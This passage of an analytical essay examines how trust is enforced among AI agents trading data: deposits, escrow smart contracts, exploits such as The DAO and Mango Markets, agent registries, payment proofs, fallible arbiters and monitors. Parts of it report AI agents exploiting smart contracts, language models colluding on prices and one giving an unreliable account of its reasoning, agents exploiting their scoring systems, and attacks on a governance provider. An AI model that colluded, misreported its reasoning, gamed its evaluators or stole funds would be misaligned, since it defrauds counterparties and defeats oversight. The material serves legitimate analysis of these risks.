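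The usual remedy is a deposit that the seller loses if it cheats. Lei and colleagues let sellers attach an $8 deposit to a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if the claim was false. Lying gained the seller an extra $2 but put the $8 at risk, so it was less profitable than selling honest high-quality goods if buyers successfully challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Fraudulent sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better. But when the sellers received messages about a price war, deposits made little difference, with 8.0 fraudulent sales per run compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. Deposits were optional, so some sellers may have lied without one.

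Deposits also cost honest sellers money. In the example with 1,000 credits, suppose the impatient agent has to deposit 200, and tying up this money costs it 2% per period. Honest work is then worth 560 credits and running off now only 500, so the deposit removes the incentive to run off, but it costs the honest agent 40 credits. If tying up the money cost 5% per period, the two options would be equally profitable. Someone also has to decide when the agent forfeits its deposit. Lei and colleagues' simulation used the true quality of every product, while *Distributional AGI Safety* would leave the decision to an independent AI overseer. An honest seller of rainfall data could lose its deposit if the overseer made a mistake.

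### Newcomers shut out

Most of these remedies make it harder to enter the market. Chard and colleagues showed how severe this effect can be by comparing three ways for simulated agents to choose partners. They measured how accurately the ratings identified liars, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with better ratings. It fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with partners that met a minimum rating and level of confidence, because nobody dealt with doubtful agents and so nobody gathered evidence about them.

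Liars without customers do little harm, so the low figure overstates the danger to buyers. But the same filter also excludes honest newcomers, which have no ratings and so can't attract the customers they need to earn them. Favouring well-rated agents without excluding the rest solves this, but some buyers then have to try unproven sellers and bear the losses when they choose badly.

Anduin has a similar gap. It can't rate a new seller until a suitable customer has paid it, and it can't give ratings to a buyer that has never bought anything. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with curated lists of approved providers. In AgentValve, a new seller pays a fee to get its first trust from one of several agents that the system treats as honest from the start. Both arrangements depend on someone the market already trusts, and honest newcomers may have to wait for approval or pay to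 enter.

A market could instead give every newcomer some initial trust, as Ye and Steinhardt did with a starting reputation of 2/3, but cheats who re-registered as newcomers would receive it too. If new agents started at 1/3 and a check still required reports from agents with a combined reputation of 2/3, an honest newcomer that saw a violation would need a second agent to report it too, while a cheat could register twice and file both reports.

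## What smart contracts show about enforcement by a ledger

A deposit deters a seller only if the seller can't take it back after cheating. On an ordinary platform, both sides have to trust the operator with the money. A smart contract holds the deposit under code that no single company can override, and people have kept large sums in such contracts since the Ethereum blockchain opened in 2015. Unlike Copperhollow's institution, these contracts have faced many determined adversaries, because anyone who finds a flaw may be able to take the money.

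### How a network runs one contract

Ethereum consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, each with its own copy of every balance and every contract. To use a contract, an agent signs a transaction, such as a payment of 100 credits into it, and sends it to the network. One node at a time puts the waiting transactions in order and publishes them as a block, along with a short code computed from the resulting state. Every other node runs the same transactions on its own copy and rejects the block if its result doesn't match the code.

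If a node tried to give its owner an extra 1,000 credits, the other nodes would reject its block. The contract's code is public, and no one can change it once it is on the ledger unless its authors built in a way to do so. As in the legality test, a transaction that fails one of the code's conditions leaves the contract's balances unchanged. Overriding the code would require a large part of the network to act together.

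The nodes that produce blocks have to put up deposits. If a node signs two conflicting blocks for the same turn, the network takes part of its deposit. The network can do this without a judge because the two signatures prove the offence.

Nodes can check each other only if they all compute exactly the same answer. A contract can therefore use only what is already on the ledger. It can't look up a web page, which might change between one node's request and the next, or call a language model, which might return different output to each node.

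### The dataset sale in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done its part. A smart contract can be that third party for the rainfall data:

1. The buyer pays the price, 100 credits, into the contract, and the seller pays in a deposit of *D* credits.
2. The seller sends the file and records its hash on the ledger, so that nobody can later dispute which file it claimed to send.
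3. The buyer has three days to object. If it doesn't, the contract pays the seller 100 credits and returns the deposit.
4. If the buyer objects, a judge named in the contract decides. If the judge finds that the data are junk, the buyer gets its 100 credits back and the seller loses the deposit.

The code enforces everything here except the verdict. How large the deposit has to be depends on how reliable that verdict is.

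Say that honest data cost the seller 60 credits to make and junk costs nothing. An honest seller earns 100 − 60 = 40. Let *q* be the chance that a seller of junk gets caught, meaning that the buyer notices, objects and wins. The cheat keeps 100 credits if it escapes and loses *D* if it doesn't, so on average it earns:

(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × *D* = 100 − *q*(100 + *D*)

Cheating stops paying once this is no more than the honest seller's 40:

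100 − *q*(100 + *D*) ≤ 40, which means *q* ≥ 60/(100 + *D*)

With no deposit, the seller is deterred from cheating only if it expects to be caught at least 60% of the time. A deposit of 50 lowers this threshold to 40%, and a deposit of 200 lowers it to 20%. These figures come from the same deterrence condition, where the gain is the 60 credits saved by not doing the work honestly and the loss is 100 plus the deposit *D*.

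The calculation assumes that the judge never rules against good data. Let *e* be the chance that an honest seller loses anyway. Its average earnings fall to 40 − *e*(100 + *D*), and honesty is the better choice only if

*q* − *e* ≥ 60/(100 + *D*)

If *e* is 10% and the deposit is 50, the judge has to catch 50% of cheats instead of 40%, and an honest seller earns 25 credits instead of 40. A larger deposit deters more cheats, but each wrongful verdict then costs an honest seller more. At a deposit of 300, the honest seller earns nothing on average and has no reason to enter the market.

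Some judges are too unreliable for any deposit to work. The sum 100 + *D* must be at least 60/(*q* − *e*) to deter cheats and no more than 40/*e* to keep honest sellers. With these prices, both are possible only if the judge is at least 2.5 times as likely to rule against junk (*q*) as against good data (*e*).

The buyer may cheat too, by objecting to good data. The contract can discourage this by making the buyer post a bond, which the buyer loses if the judge rules for the seller. If the judge upholds one false objection in ten, the buyer gains 100 credits a tenth of the time and loses the bond otherwise, so a bond of about 11 credits makes false objections unprofitable. An honest buyer also has to risk the same bond to object to bad data.

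### The DAO and the fork that reversed a theft

The best-known failure of a smart contract is that of The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, whose members were to vote on which projects to finance. In about a month in 2016, it raised some 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. On 17 June, an attacker began draining the fund and soon held 3.6 million ether, worth about $45 million at the sale price.

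The contract paid departing members before it reduced their recorded balances. On Ethereum, paying a contract can run that contract's code, and the attacker's code requested another withdrawal while the old balance was still recorded. The imaginary data platform had a similar flaw when it checked two payments before subtracting either.

Every node ran these withdrawals correctly and got the same result. The network had enforced the code exactly as written, although hardly any member of The DAO would have agreed to that code if they had understood it. Two days after the attack, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, argued in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that the word "theft" makes sense here only because what a contract does can differ from what people intended. If the code were the whole agreement, the attacker would have received a donation. Buterin did not expect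 any technique to close this gap completely, since people can't fully state what they intend. A mathematical proof can show that a buyer will get either the agreed token or a full refund, but not that the contract is fair.

The design did help in one way, by locking the stolen ether in a successor contract for 28 days, which gave others time to respond. Fortune (2016) reported that a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried, in effect, to steal the money back, and partly succeeded.

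The full remedy was a "hard fork", a change to the software that the nodes run. On 20 July, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the rescuers' contracts into a recovery contract, where The DAO's members could collect it. The official specification in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* records that the fork transferred ether from a list of accounts without the account holders' signatures. The fork left earlier transactions in the ledger. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85% of miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, adopted the fork.

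A minority kept running the old software, on which the attacker still had the ether. They named their chain Ethereum Classic and adopted the principle that "code is law". Their declaration of independence (Ethereum Classic, 2016) argued that a shared ledger is valuable because nobody's moral judgement can change it, and asked who should decide what is right in a community spread over many countries and legal systems. It also objected to the procedure, saying that the Ethereum Foundation had first called an online poll on the fork unofficial, then contradicted this a day before making its decision.

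Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, explained that "code is law" means only that what the blockchain executes is final, and that it has nothing to do with contract law or criminal law. A supporter of this principle could therefore want the attacker imprisoned and still oppose the fork.

Before the vote on the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and left the matter to the community. After the fork, Buterin (2016) said in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain because most users and developers had moved there, and that it had never opposed others running a different chain.

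The fork was a retroactive change to the rules, like those in King's thesis on institutions, but no rule had settled in advance who could make such a change or how, so the complaint about procedure is a good one. The fork still worked as a remedy for this one theft, and those who disliked it could stay on the old chain. But almost nobody else can get a fork. A buyer that loses 100 credits to a faulty escrow contract will not persuade thousands of operators to change their software, so ordinary deals on both chains are about as final as Ethereum Classic's supporters wanted.

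### Contracts under attack from AI

Until recently, small contracts had some protection because they were too small to interest a skilled thief, but that protection is disappearing. In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together broke 207 of them. Models might remember published attacks, so the results for contracts exploited after their training data ended are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke 19 of these, about 56%, for a simulated $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

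In October 2025, the researchers also tried Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 contracts in current use with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. A complete run with GPT-5 cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have broken even. However, the cost of a successful attack was falling quickly. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

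The average scan cost $1.22. If an escrow contract for a dataset holds $150, the price and the deposit together, a scan is worth the money to an attacker when the chance of finding a way to take everything is more than about 0.8%. The models that break contracts can also audit them, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so the seller, the buyer or whoever wrote the contract can buy the same scan before any money goes in. If thousands of sales use the same escrow code, they share both the protection of a good audit and the risk from any flaw it misses.

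It is less clear how good such an audit would be. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 47.5% at finding known flaws. Repair seemed much easier with help. The same paper cites an earlier result in which GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Repair rates were lower in *CyberChainBench* (2026), which covers 541 real cases. The best model, Opus 4.7, repaired 22.6% of easy cases and 11.1% of hard ones, while the top models exploited more than a quarter of the hard ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so these figures are out of date.

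However skilled both become, an attacker has an advantage over an auditor because the attacker needs only one flaw, while the auditor has to find them all. On a ledger, the auditor's best chance to do so is before the contract goes live. Many developers therefore keep a key that lets them change the code later. Whoever holds the key can fix flaws but can also rewrite the rules, so the agents are again trusting a person or a company.

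### Facts that the ledger cannot observe

Even a perfectly coded smart contract that depends on the weather or a market price has to wait until someone writes that fact on the ledger, through a channel called a data feed or oracle. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the integrity of these feeds, along with correct code and the safekeeping of keys, among the trust problems that blockchain automation does not solve.

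Such a problem caused the collapse of Mango Markets, an exchange run by smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. Users could borrow against the value of their holdings, which the contracts took from a feed of market prices. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to place a large bet with himself on the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token, which few people traded. He then bought MNGO on the markets that supplied the feed, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. One of his accounts now showed an enormous profit, and the contracts let him borrow more than $110 million of other users' deposits against it. The price soon fell back, leaving the exchange with worthless security for the loan. After negotiating with the exchange's members, Eisenberg returned about $67 million.

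The feed correctly reported prices that a buyer had paid, but the code then treated a price that lasted for minutes as the value of the holdings. Eisenberg publicly defended the trades as a legal use of the exchange as designed. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the judge overturned the verdicts in May 2025, in part because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the exchange. If an exchange admits anyone and requires no promises from them, a court has little basis for ruling against them afterwards.

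The usual defence is to take the median of several independent sources. The median ignores an extreme figure, so one dishonest source can't set the value. It doesn't help if someone changes what all the sources measure. The contract then depends on that change being expensive. Moving the price of a heavily traded currency costs far more than moving the price of MNGO, and averaging MNGO's price over a day would have forced Eisenberg to keep it high for much longer.

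Rainfall readings can be falsified in the same way. In the United States, a federal insurance programme pays ranchers when official gauges record too little rain. In 2024, two Colorado ranchers agreed to pay about $6.6 million in penalties and restitution after people tampered with the gauges to trigger payments. A smart contract using the same false readings would also have paid.

A feed could help with the accuracy rule in the dataset sale by letting the contract compare the seller's figures with official readings. It is more useful for spot checks than for checking the whole dataset, because a buyer who had official readings for the whole valley and the whole year would hardly need the seller's data. The contract could, for example, compare a few days of readings at the one place where an official gauge stands near one of the seller's. That would catch invented figures but not careful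 fraud at the other gauges.

### Human judges return

Most questions of quality have no data feed to settle them, so somebody has to inspect the goods. A challenge period, such as the three-day window in the escrow contract, is a common way to keep this rare. The contract treats a delivery as good unless someone objects in time, so most sales never reach a judge. But a buyer still pays for faulty goods if its agent is offline for all three days or discovers the fault on the fourth.

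When someone does object, the contract can send the case to a named arbiter or to a jury. Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, uses juries. People who want to serve lock up a token called PNK, and a program draws jurors at random, favoring those who locked up more. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the escrow contract carries out the majority's decision. Jurors who voted with the majority earn a fee and receive some of the tokens locked up by those who voted against it. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury if it pays for one.

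The payments are meant to make jurors vote honestly. A juror who can't talk to the others has to guess how they will vote, and the true answer is the most obvious guess. But the system rewards agreement, because it has no other measure of truth. If the evidence makes invented rainfall figures look convincing, a juror who realizes they are false may still expect the others to believe them, and then earns more by voting the same way as the others.

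A jury can still make a deposit workable where a single judge could not. Imagine that every sale goes to judgment and that each juror is right 70% of the time, whether the data are good or junk. With one juror, *q* is 0.7 and *e* is 0.3, which falls short of the required ratio of 2.5, so no deposit works. A majority of three such jurors is right 78.4% of the time if they err independently:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

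The ratio is now 0.784/0.216, or about 3.6, and any deposit from about 6 to 85 credits deters cheats while letting honest sellers profit. The gain depends on jurors making errors independently of each other. If misleading evidence leaves each juror only 40% likely to be right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger jury does worse. Three jurors' fees can also use up much of the money from a 100-credit sale.

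A vote by token holders can go wrong, as one did in March 2025 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on news events. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have a short time to object, and holders of a token called UMA vote on the cases still in dispute. In one market, with about $7 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The two countries had signed nothing, but the token holders voted "yes", and everyone who had bet on "no" lost their stake. News reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder using three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but gave no refunds.

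The contracts paid out the same way whether that holder voted to make money or honestly read Ukraine's statements as agreement. A verdict on a ledger is final even if it is wrong. Weighting votes by tokens also gives more votes to people who can buy more tokens, and they may not know enough about rain gauges, for example, to settle a dispute about rainfall.

### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

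The contracts so far deal with one sale at a time. Agents also need to learn about a stranger before any sale begins, and A2A leaves them with the stranger's own card. ERC-8004 is an attempt to add what is missing. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, as Uttam Singh (2026) recounts in a guide for the blockchain company Alchemy, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It has three registries:

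- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, which can include its A2A card.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is for the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

An identity here is a token that its owner can sell. A seller that wants a good reputation can therefore buy an identity that already has one, along with all its feedback.

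Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, together with about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
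| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Overall, only about 7% of the registrations had a valid file listing a service. Most of the rest are placeholders. These aren't necessarily dishonest, since a company may reserve names before it has agents to use them, but they make the number of registrations a poor guide to how many agents are for hire. Anyone can register, and according to *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), an entry in such a registry means only as much as it costs to create.

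The feedback is worse. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate the agent, even if they have never dealt with it, and an owner can get round this restriction by opening a second account. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind agents use there. The scores also lack a common scale. Some run from 0 to 100 and some from 0 to 5, while others record a yes or no, or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even scores with the same label, "review", include both five-point and hundred-point ratings.

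The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average of whichever ratings the caller selects, and ratings have practically no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Without filtering, a single new rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Submitting a rating on Base cost a median of $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average and setting a fixed range for each kind of score, which would stop one rating from distorting the summary this much.

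The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain because Xiong and colleagues identified them by checking whether their accounts got their first funds from the same source. One person running many accounts would fit this pattern, but so might a company that sets up wallets for many unrelated customers. The finding that nearly all the feedback lacks evidence doesn't depend on this method, and it would be enough to make the scores unusable.

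An earlier design might have avoided some of this. In one draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, scores ran from 0 to 100, and an agent had to authorise a client, normally when it accepted a task, before that client could rate it. The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither rule. Authorisation would have blocked attacks by strangers, but a dishonest seller could have authorised its own accounts and refused to authorise the buyers it meant to cheat. According to the draft, authorisation only partly reduced spam.

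One developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that the standard is basically a registry of service addresses and that its title, "Trustless Agents", promises too much. The objection is fair, judging by the evidence from the standard's first months. Others were expected to build better scoring on top of the raw records, but their services would still depend on feedback that almost never comes with evidence.

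### Payments that prove less than they seem to

To improve feedback, Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting it only from customers who have paid. The natural source of proof is x402, the payment system that Anduin's ratings come from. Coinbase launched it in May 2025. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a weather reading, the server replies with a price. The agent signs a permission to transfer that amount in a digital currency tied to the dollar. A company called a facilitator puts the transfer on the ledger and pays the network's fee, and the server then sends the reading.

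The ledger enforces only the transfer. Like AP2, x402 doesn't check the quality of the goods, and it has no escrow to return the money if nothing arrives. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) notes that the facilitator runs outside the ledger, where neither the protocol nor the client can verify that it works correctly, and shows that a client can pay and receive nothing. This matters for a purchase like a year's data at 100 credits, but may not matter much for a reading that costs a cent, since a cheated buyer can go elsewhere.

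A payment also proves less about the customer than we might expect. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in all. They traced where the payers' money came from and where it went afterwards, and sorted the payments into three groups:

| Who paid whom | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money went round a closed loop | 21.2% |
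| Both wallets belonged to one linked group | 63.8% |
| The money left the payer's group, or the payer belonged to no known group | 15.0% |

The first group made up 54% of the money. Payments within a linked group aren't necessarily fake, because a company that manages wallets for many customers would produce the same pattern, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, and they put genuine trade between that figure and $20.3 million. The width of that range mostly shows how little information the ledger contains about who is behind an account.

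Fake payments are common partly because they are cheap. The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. Owners who pay themselves get the money back and can repeat the payment as often as they like. If the reputation registry required proof of payment, a fraudster could buy from itself and attach a valid receipt to each review. The requirement would still help by shutting out reviewers who never bought anything. To make fake praise expensive, a rating system would also have to count only money that ends up with someone the fraudster doesn't control, as Anduin is meant to do.

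### A false claim that nobody can delete

All these records are authentic, but a ledger doesn't prove that a claim is true, and neither does the signature on an agent card. If a seller registers the false claim that it has 40 rain gauges, no node checks whether the gauges exist. The nodes check each other's arithmetic, so adding more of them makes the record harder to change but doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. According to Ethereum's draft, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work.

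A permanent record does make some lies harder. The seller can't later deny its claim, as with a signed card. If it also put the file's hash on the ledger, it can't swap the file for a better one after a complaint.

But a permanent record also preserves false accusations. In the reputation registry, only the reviewer can withdraw a review, and the registry marks it as withdrawn but keeps it. If a rival falsely accuses an honest seller of fraud, the seller can attach a reply, and a buyer's agent then has to decide which of them to believe.

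ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to settle such questions. A validator could repeat an agent's work and record whether the results match, risking a deposit if it reports falsely. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three main networks during their study, and the draft standard leaves validators' payments and penalties to whoever builds the checking services. Repeating the work suits a calculation, where the inputs are known and a wrong answer is easy to spot. It would do little to verify the rainfall data, because a validator that reran the seller's program on invented gauge readings would get the same false totals.

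## When the arbiter is wrong or untrustworthy, and what can check or replace it

If rerunning the seller's program can't show whether its rainfall figures are true, someone has to judge them, and both agents then depend on the judge. The main objection to outside enforcement is that it moves trust from the other agent to the enforcer, who may be able to do more harm, since a dishonest platform can cheat everyone who trades on it and a dishonest seller only its own customers. An enforcer may fail because it sees too little, misjudges what it sees, or favours one side.

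### What a monitor misses

In the robot example by Criado and Such, no robot may enter an occupied office, but cameras cover only some of the corridors. Two robots enter office A, where there is already a third, through corridors without cameras, so the monitor detects no violation. A camera then records one of the two leaving office A. The monitor has data showing that this robot started in office E, so it can infer that the robot entered A while the third was there.

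Criado and Such simulated this building with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations each monitor caught.

| Corridors with a camera | Ordinary monitor | Monitor that infers missing moves: act identified | Monitor that infers missing moves: further violations established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
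| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The ordinary monitor catches a smaller share of violations than the share of corridors with cameras, probably because it has to detect both that a robot moved and that the office was occupied. Inference helps considerably, but with cameras in 60% of the corridors it still misses almost a fifth of violations, and with no cameras it catches none.

Some breaches don't show up in any single agent's record, even a complete one. Suppose two agents bid for datasets, and each bids 60 credits half the time and 100 the other half. If they bid independently, at least one bids 100 in three out of four auctions, so the winning bid averages 90. If they always bid the same amount, the average falls to 80 and the sellers lose 10 credits per auction, although each agent's bids look the same as before. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* argues that audits comparing one agent's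 prices with a competitive benchmark cannot detect this kind of coordination.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, likewise concludes that no single firm's records can show whether agents collude. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either. In one study it describes, the most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate but gave an unreliable account of its reasoning. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. An institution that sees every firm's bids is better placed to detect collusion than agents that watch only their own partners.

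### When most of the accused are innocent

Suppose a judge examines 1,000 trades, of which 20 break a rule. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant trades, so it flags 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 compliant trades. Only 18 of the 67 flagged trades, or 27%, broke the rule.

The result depends heavily on how common breaches are among the trades the judge examines:

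| Case | Guilty trades flagged | Honest trades flagged | Share of flagged trades that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trades, 20 breaches | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| The same, but the judge wrongly flags only 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 1,000 trades, 2 breaches | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| Only 100 trades that drew complaints, 15 breaches | 13.5 | 4.25 | 76% |

The first judge would still be an excellent deterrent. It is 18 times as likely to rule against a cheat as against an honest seller, and the escrow contract for the rainfall data needed a ratio of only 2.5. Deterrence depends on the judge's two error rates, but the share of guilty verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many agents cheat. That share grows as deterrence reduces cheating. If the threat of punishment reduces breaches from 20 to 2 in every 1,000 trades, almost everyone the judge rules against is innocent.

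Judging only the trades that someone complains about greatly improves the odds, as the last row shows, though it misses five unreported breaches in that example. The improvement depends on honest complaints, because trades that rivals report at random are no more likely to be breaches than any others.

An arbiter's error rate varies with its task. The judge in CT-Bench, which only had to compare moves with a contract, almost never wrongly approved a move, while Copperhollow's tribunal, which had to infer causes, often blamed innocent parties. A measured error rate may also understate the problem, because capable agents have exploited flaws in the systems that score them.

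### An arbiter with interests of its own

A platform that sells its own rainfall data has a reason to rule against competing sellers. Companies that run marketplaces often sell on them too. In December 2022, Amazon settled two European Commission cases by promising, among other things, not to use independent sellers' private data in its own retail business. The settlement did not establish that Amazon had broken the law.

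A small bias is hard for its victims to detect. Suppose a platform's judge wrongly rules against honest sellers in 5% of sales, and the platform quietly raises this to 8% for its rivals. A rival with 50 sales would expect four wrongful verdicts instead of two or three. But an unbiased judge with a 5% error rate would produce four or more about a quarter of the time, so the rival can't prove bias from its own record. Many rivals could detect the bias by pooling their records, if they knew which verdicts were wrong.

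An independent arbiter can take bribes. Suppose it earns 2 credits per case, values each case's fee at 90% of the previous one's, and would lose all future work if it were caught. Its honest income is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 credits. A seller that stands to lose 150 credits in a dispute could offer more than that. Higher fees would make the arbiter harder to bribe, but the honest agents would have to pay them.

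### Records and verdicts that anyone can recompute

The least demanding remedy is to keep the arbiter and let others check its work, which requires a log that the arbiter can't secretly rewrite. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 17, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 18, and repairing entry 18 breaks the match with entry 19. The arbiter could still recompute every later entry, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash, for instance on a public ledger. The rewritten log would then no longer match that copy.

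With such a log and a published rule, outsiders can repeat the arbiter's calculation. If a platform suspends any seller with more than three upheld complaints in 90 days, a suspended seller can count its own upheld complaints, and a rival can check whether the platform applies the same limit to its own shop.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system of this kind run by Kroehl's company, MolTrust. An agent carries a signed statement of its limits, such as a maximum payment, a cap of 20 requests an hour and permitted working hours. The system compares a proposed action with these limits and signs a verdict that anyone can recompute. The agent's operator then decides whether to act on the verdict.

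Kroehl also wants outsiders to be able to check whether marketplaces apply their own admission rules, which owners can currently do behind closed doors. Someone has to collect the evidence for such a check, and whoever does so could become the new party that everyone has to trust. Kroehl's answer is a fixed formula that anyone can apply to public data. It combines five conditions, which all have to hold:

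- Enough time has passed since the thresholds became public.
- Enough parties rely on the rules.
- Those parties belong to enough independent groups.
- No single party has too much weight.
- No single group has too much weight.

The combination makes fraud harder than a simple count of supporters would, because thousands of invented accounts are still not independent. But these conditions describe the parties that rely on the rules, and a seller that wants to challenge its own suspension also needs the record of its case. Kroehl acknowledges that a single organisation still runs the system's registry.

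Recomputing a verdict can show that an arbiter miscounted or applied the rule selectively. It can't reveal a complaint that the platform never logged, unless the buyer kept a signed receipt. It also doesn't settle questions that require judgement, such as whether rainfall figures are "accurate".

### Sealed hardware and a second judge

Sometimes the evidence is too confidential to publish. The arbiter can then run its judging program in a sealed area that some processors provide, whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer put there. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets the buyer and the seller confirm that the arbiter is running the program they agreed on before they send it their private records.

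With attestation, agents no longer have to trust the operator's word about its software, but they do have to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an arbiter's operator has. The chip also doesn't correct a bad judging program, so if the program wrongly flags 5% of honest trades, it will still do so in the sealed area.

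A second judge can reduce such errors. Suppose all 67 flagged traders in the earlier example appeal to another judge with the same error rates, and the two judges' mistakes are independent. The second judge upholds about 16 of the 18 correct verdicts and only two or three of the 49 wrongful ones, so 87% of the final verdicts are correct. This adds fairly little work, since the second judge examines 67 cases instead of 1,000. But about two guilty traders now escape on appeal, in addition to the two that the first judge missed. The victims of the traders the first judge missed would need a right of appeal as well.

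If both judges are copies of the same language model with similar instructions, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the second judge may repeat the first's wrongful verdicts. Two judges that work for the same platform may also share its bias.

Separating rule-writing, detection, judgement and punishment also limits what one dishonest party can do. For example, a party that detects breaches but can't issue fines has to persuade a judge first. This protects agents only if different organisations hold the roles, and each extra organisation adds cost and delay.

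### A central provider and its alternatives

*SAGA* (2025), a security architecture for AI agents, shows how much a central authority can do. A company called the Provider registers every agent under a verified human owner. Each owner states which agents may contact theirs, and how often. When a buyer's agent wants to reach a seller's agent, the process works as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asks the Provider for the seller's contact details.
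2. The Provider checks the seller's policy and how many contacts it still allows.
3. If the policy permits the contact, the Provider sends the details and a one-time key.
4. The two agents use this key to create an access token, which expires after a set time or number of requests.
5. They then communicate directly until the token expires.

The Provider thus checks who may talk to whom without handling every message. Longer-lasting tokens reduce the Provider's load, but they also give an attacker who takes over an agent more time to use its access.

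This protects agents from one another as long as the Provider is honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens if an attacker controls part of the Provider, and identifies six kinds of harm. The Provider could lock out legitimate users, admit agents that no real person answers for, leak private data, stop owners from shutting down their agents, allow forbidden contacts or block permitted ones.

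SAGA's designers suggest running several copies of the Provider, so that the service survives if some of them crash. But a crashed copy is silent, while a dishonest one can send false answers. Laws and colleagues therefore built three defences and compared them with the original system on its most common type of request:

| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
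| Replication that withstands dishonest copies | A decision counts only if enough copies agree on it | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud company or the system's operator examines network, machine and database logs | About 95% |
| Auditing | Agents' owners send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

Replication can prevent a false decision from taking effect, whereas monitoring and auditing can only detect it. This difference matters most for leaked data, because replacing the Provider doesn't make the data private again. Laws and colleagues also propose a hybrid in which only the most sensitive agents use the replicated service, which at best responds about half as fast as SAGA.

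Auditing works well against a Provider that cheats widely. If it gives false answers to 1% of requests and can't recognise tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. But if it cheats only one seller, tests by other owners may never reveal it. Monitoring depends on the honesty of whoever reads the logs, which may be the same cloud company whose employees could tamper with the Provider.

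*InterSAGE* tries to do without a central provider of this kind. The companies that distribute skills and tools sign credentials for the agents that have them. Each agent also keeps a hash chain of its actions, and the kernel of its machine's operating system signs the chain with a protected key. A buyer can check these signatures without asking a central service.

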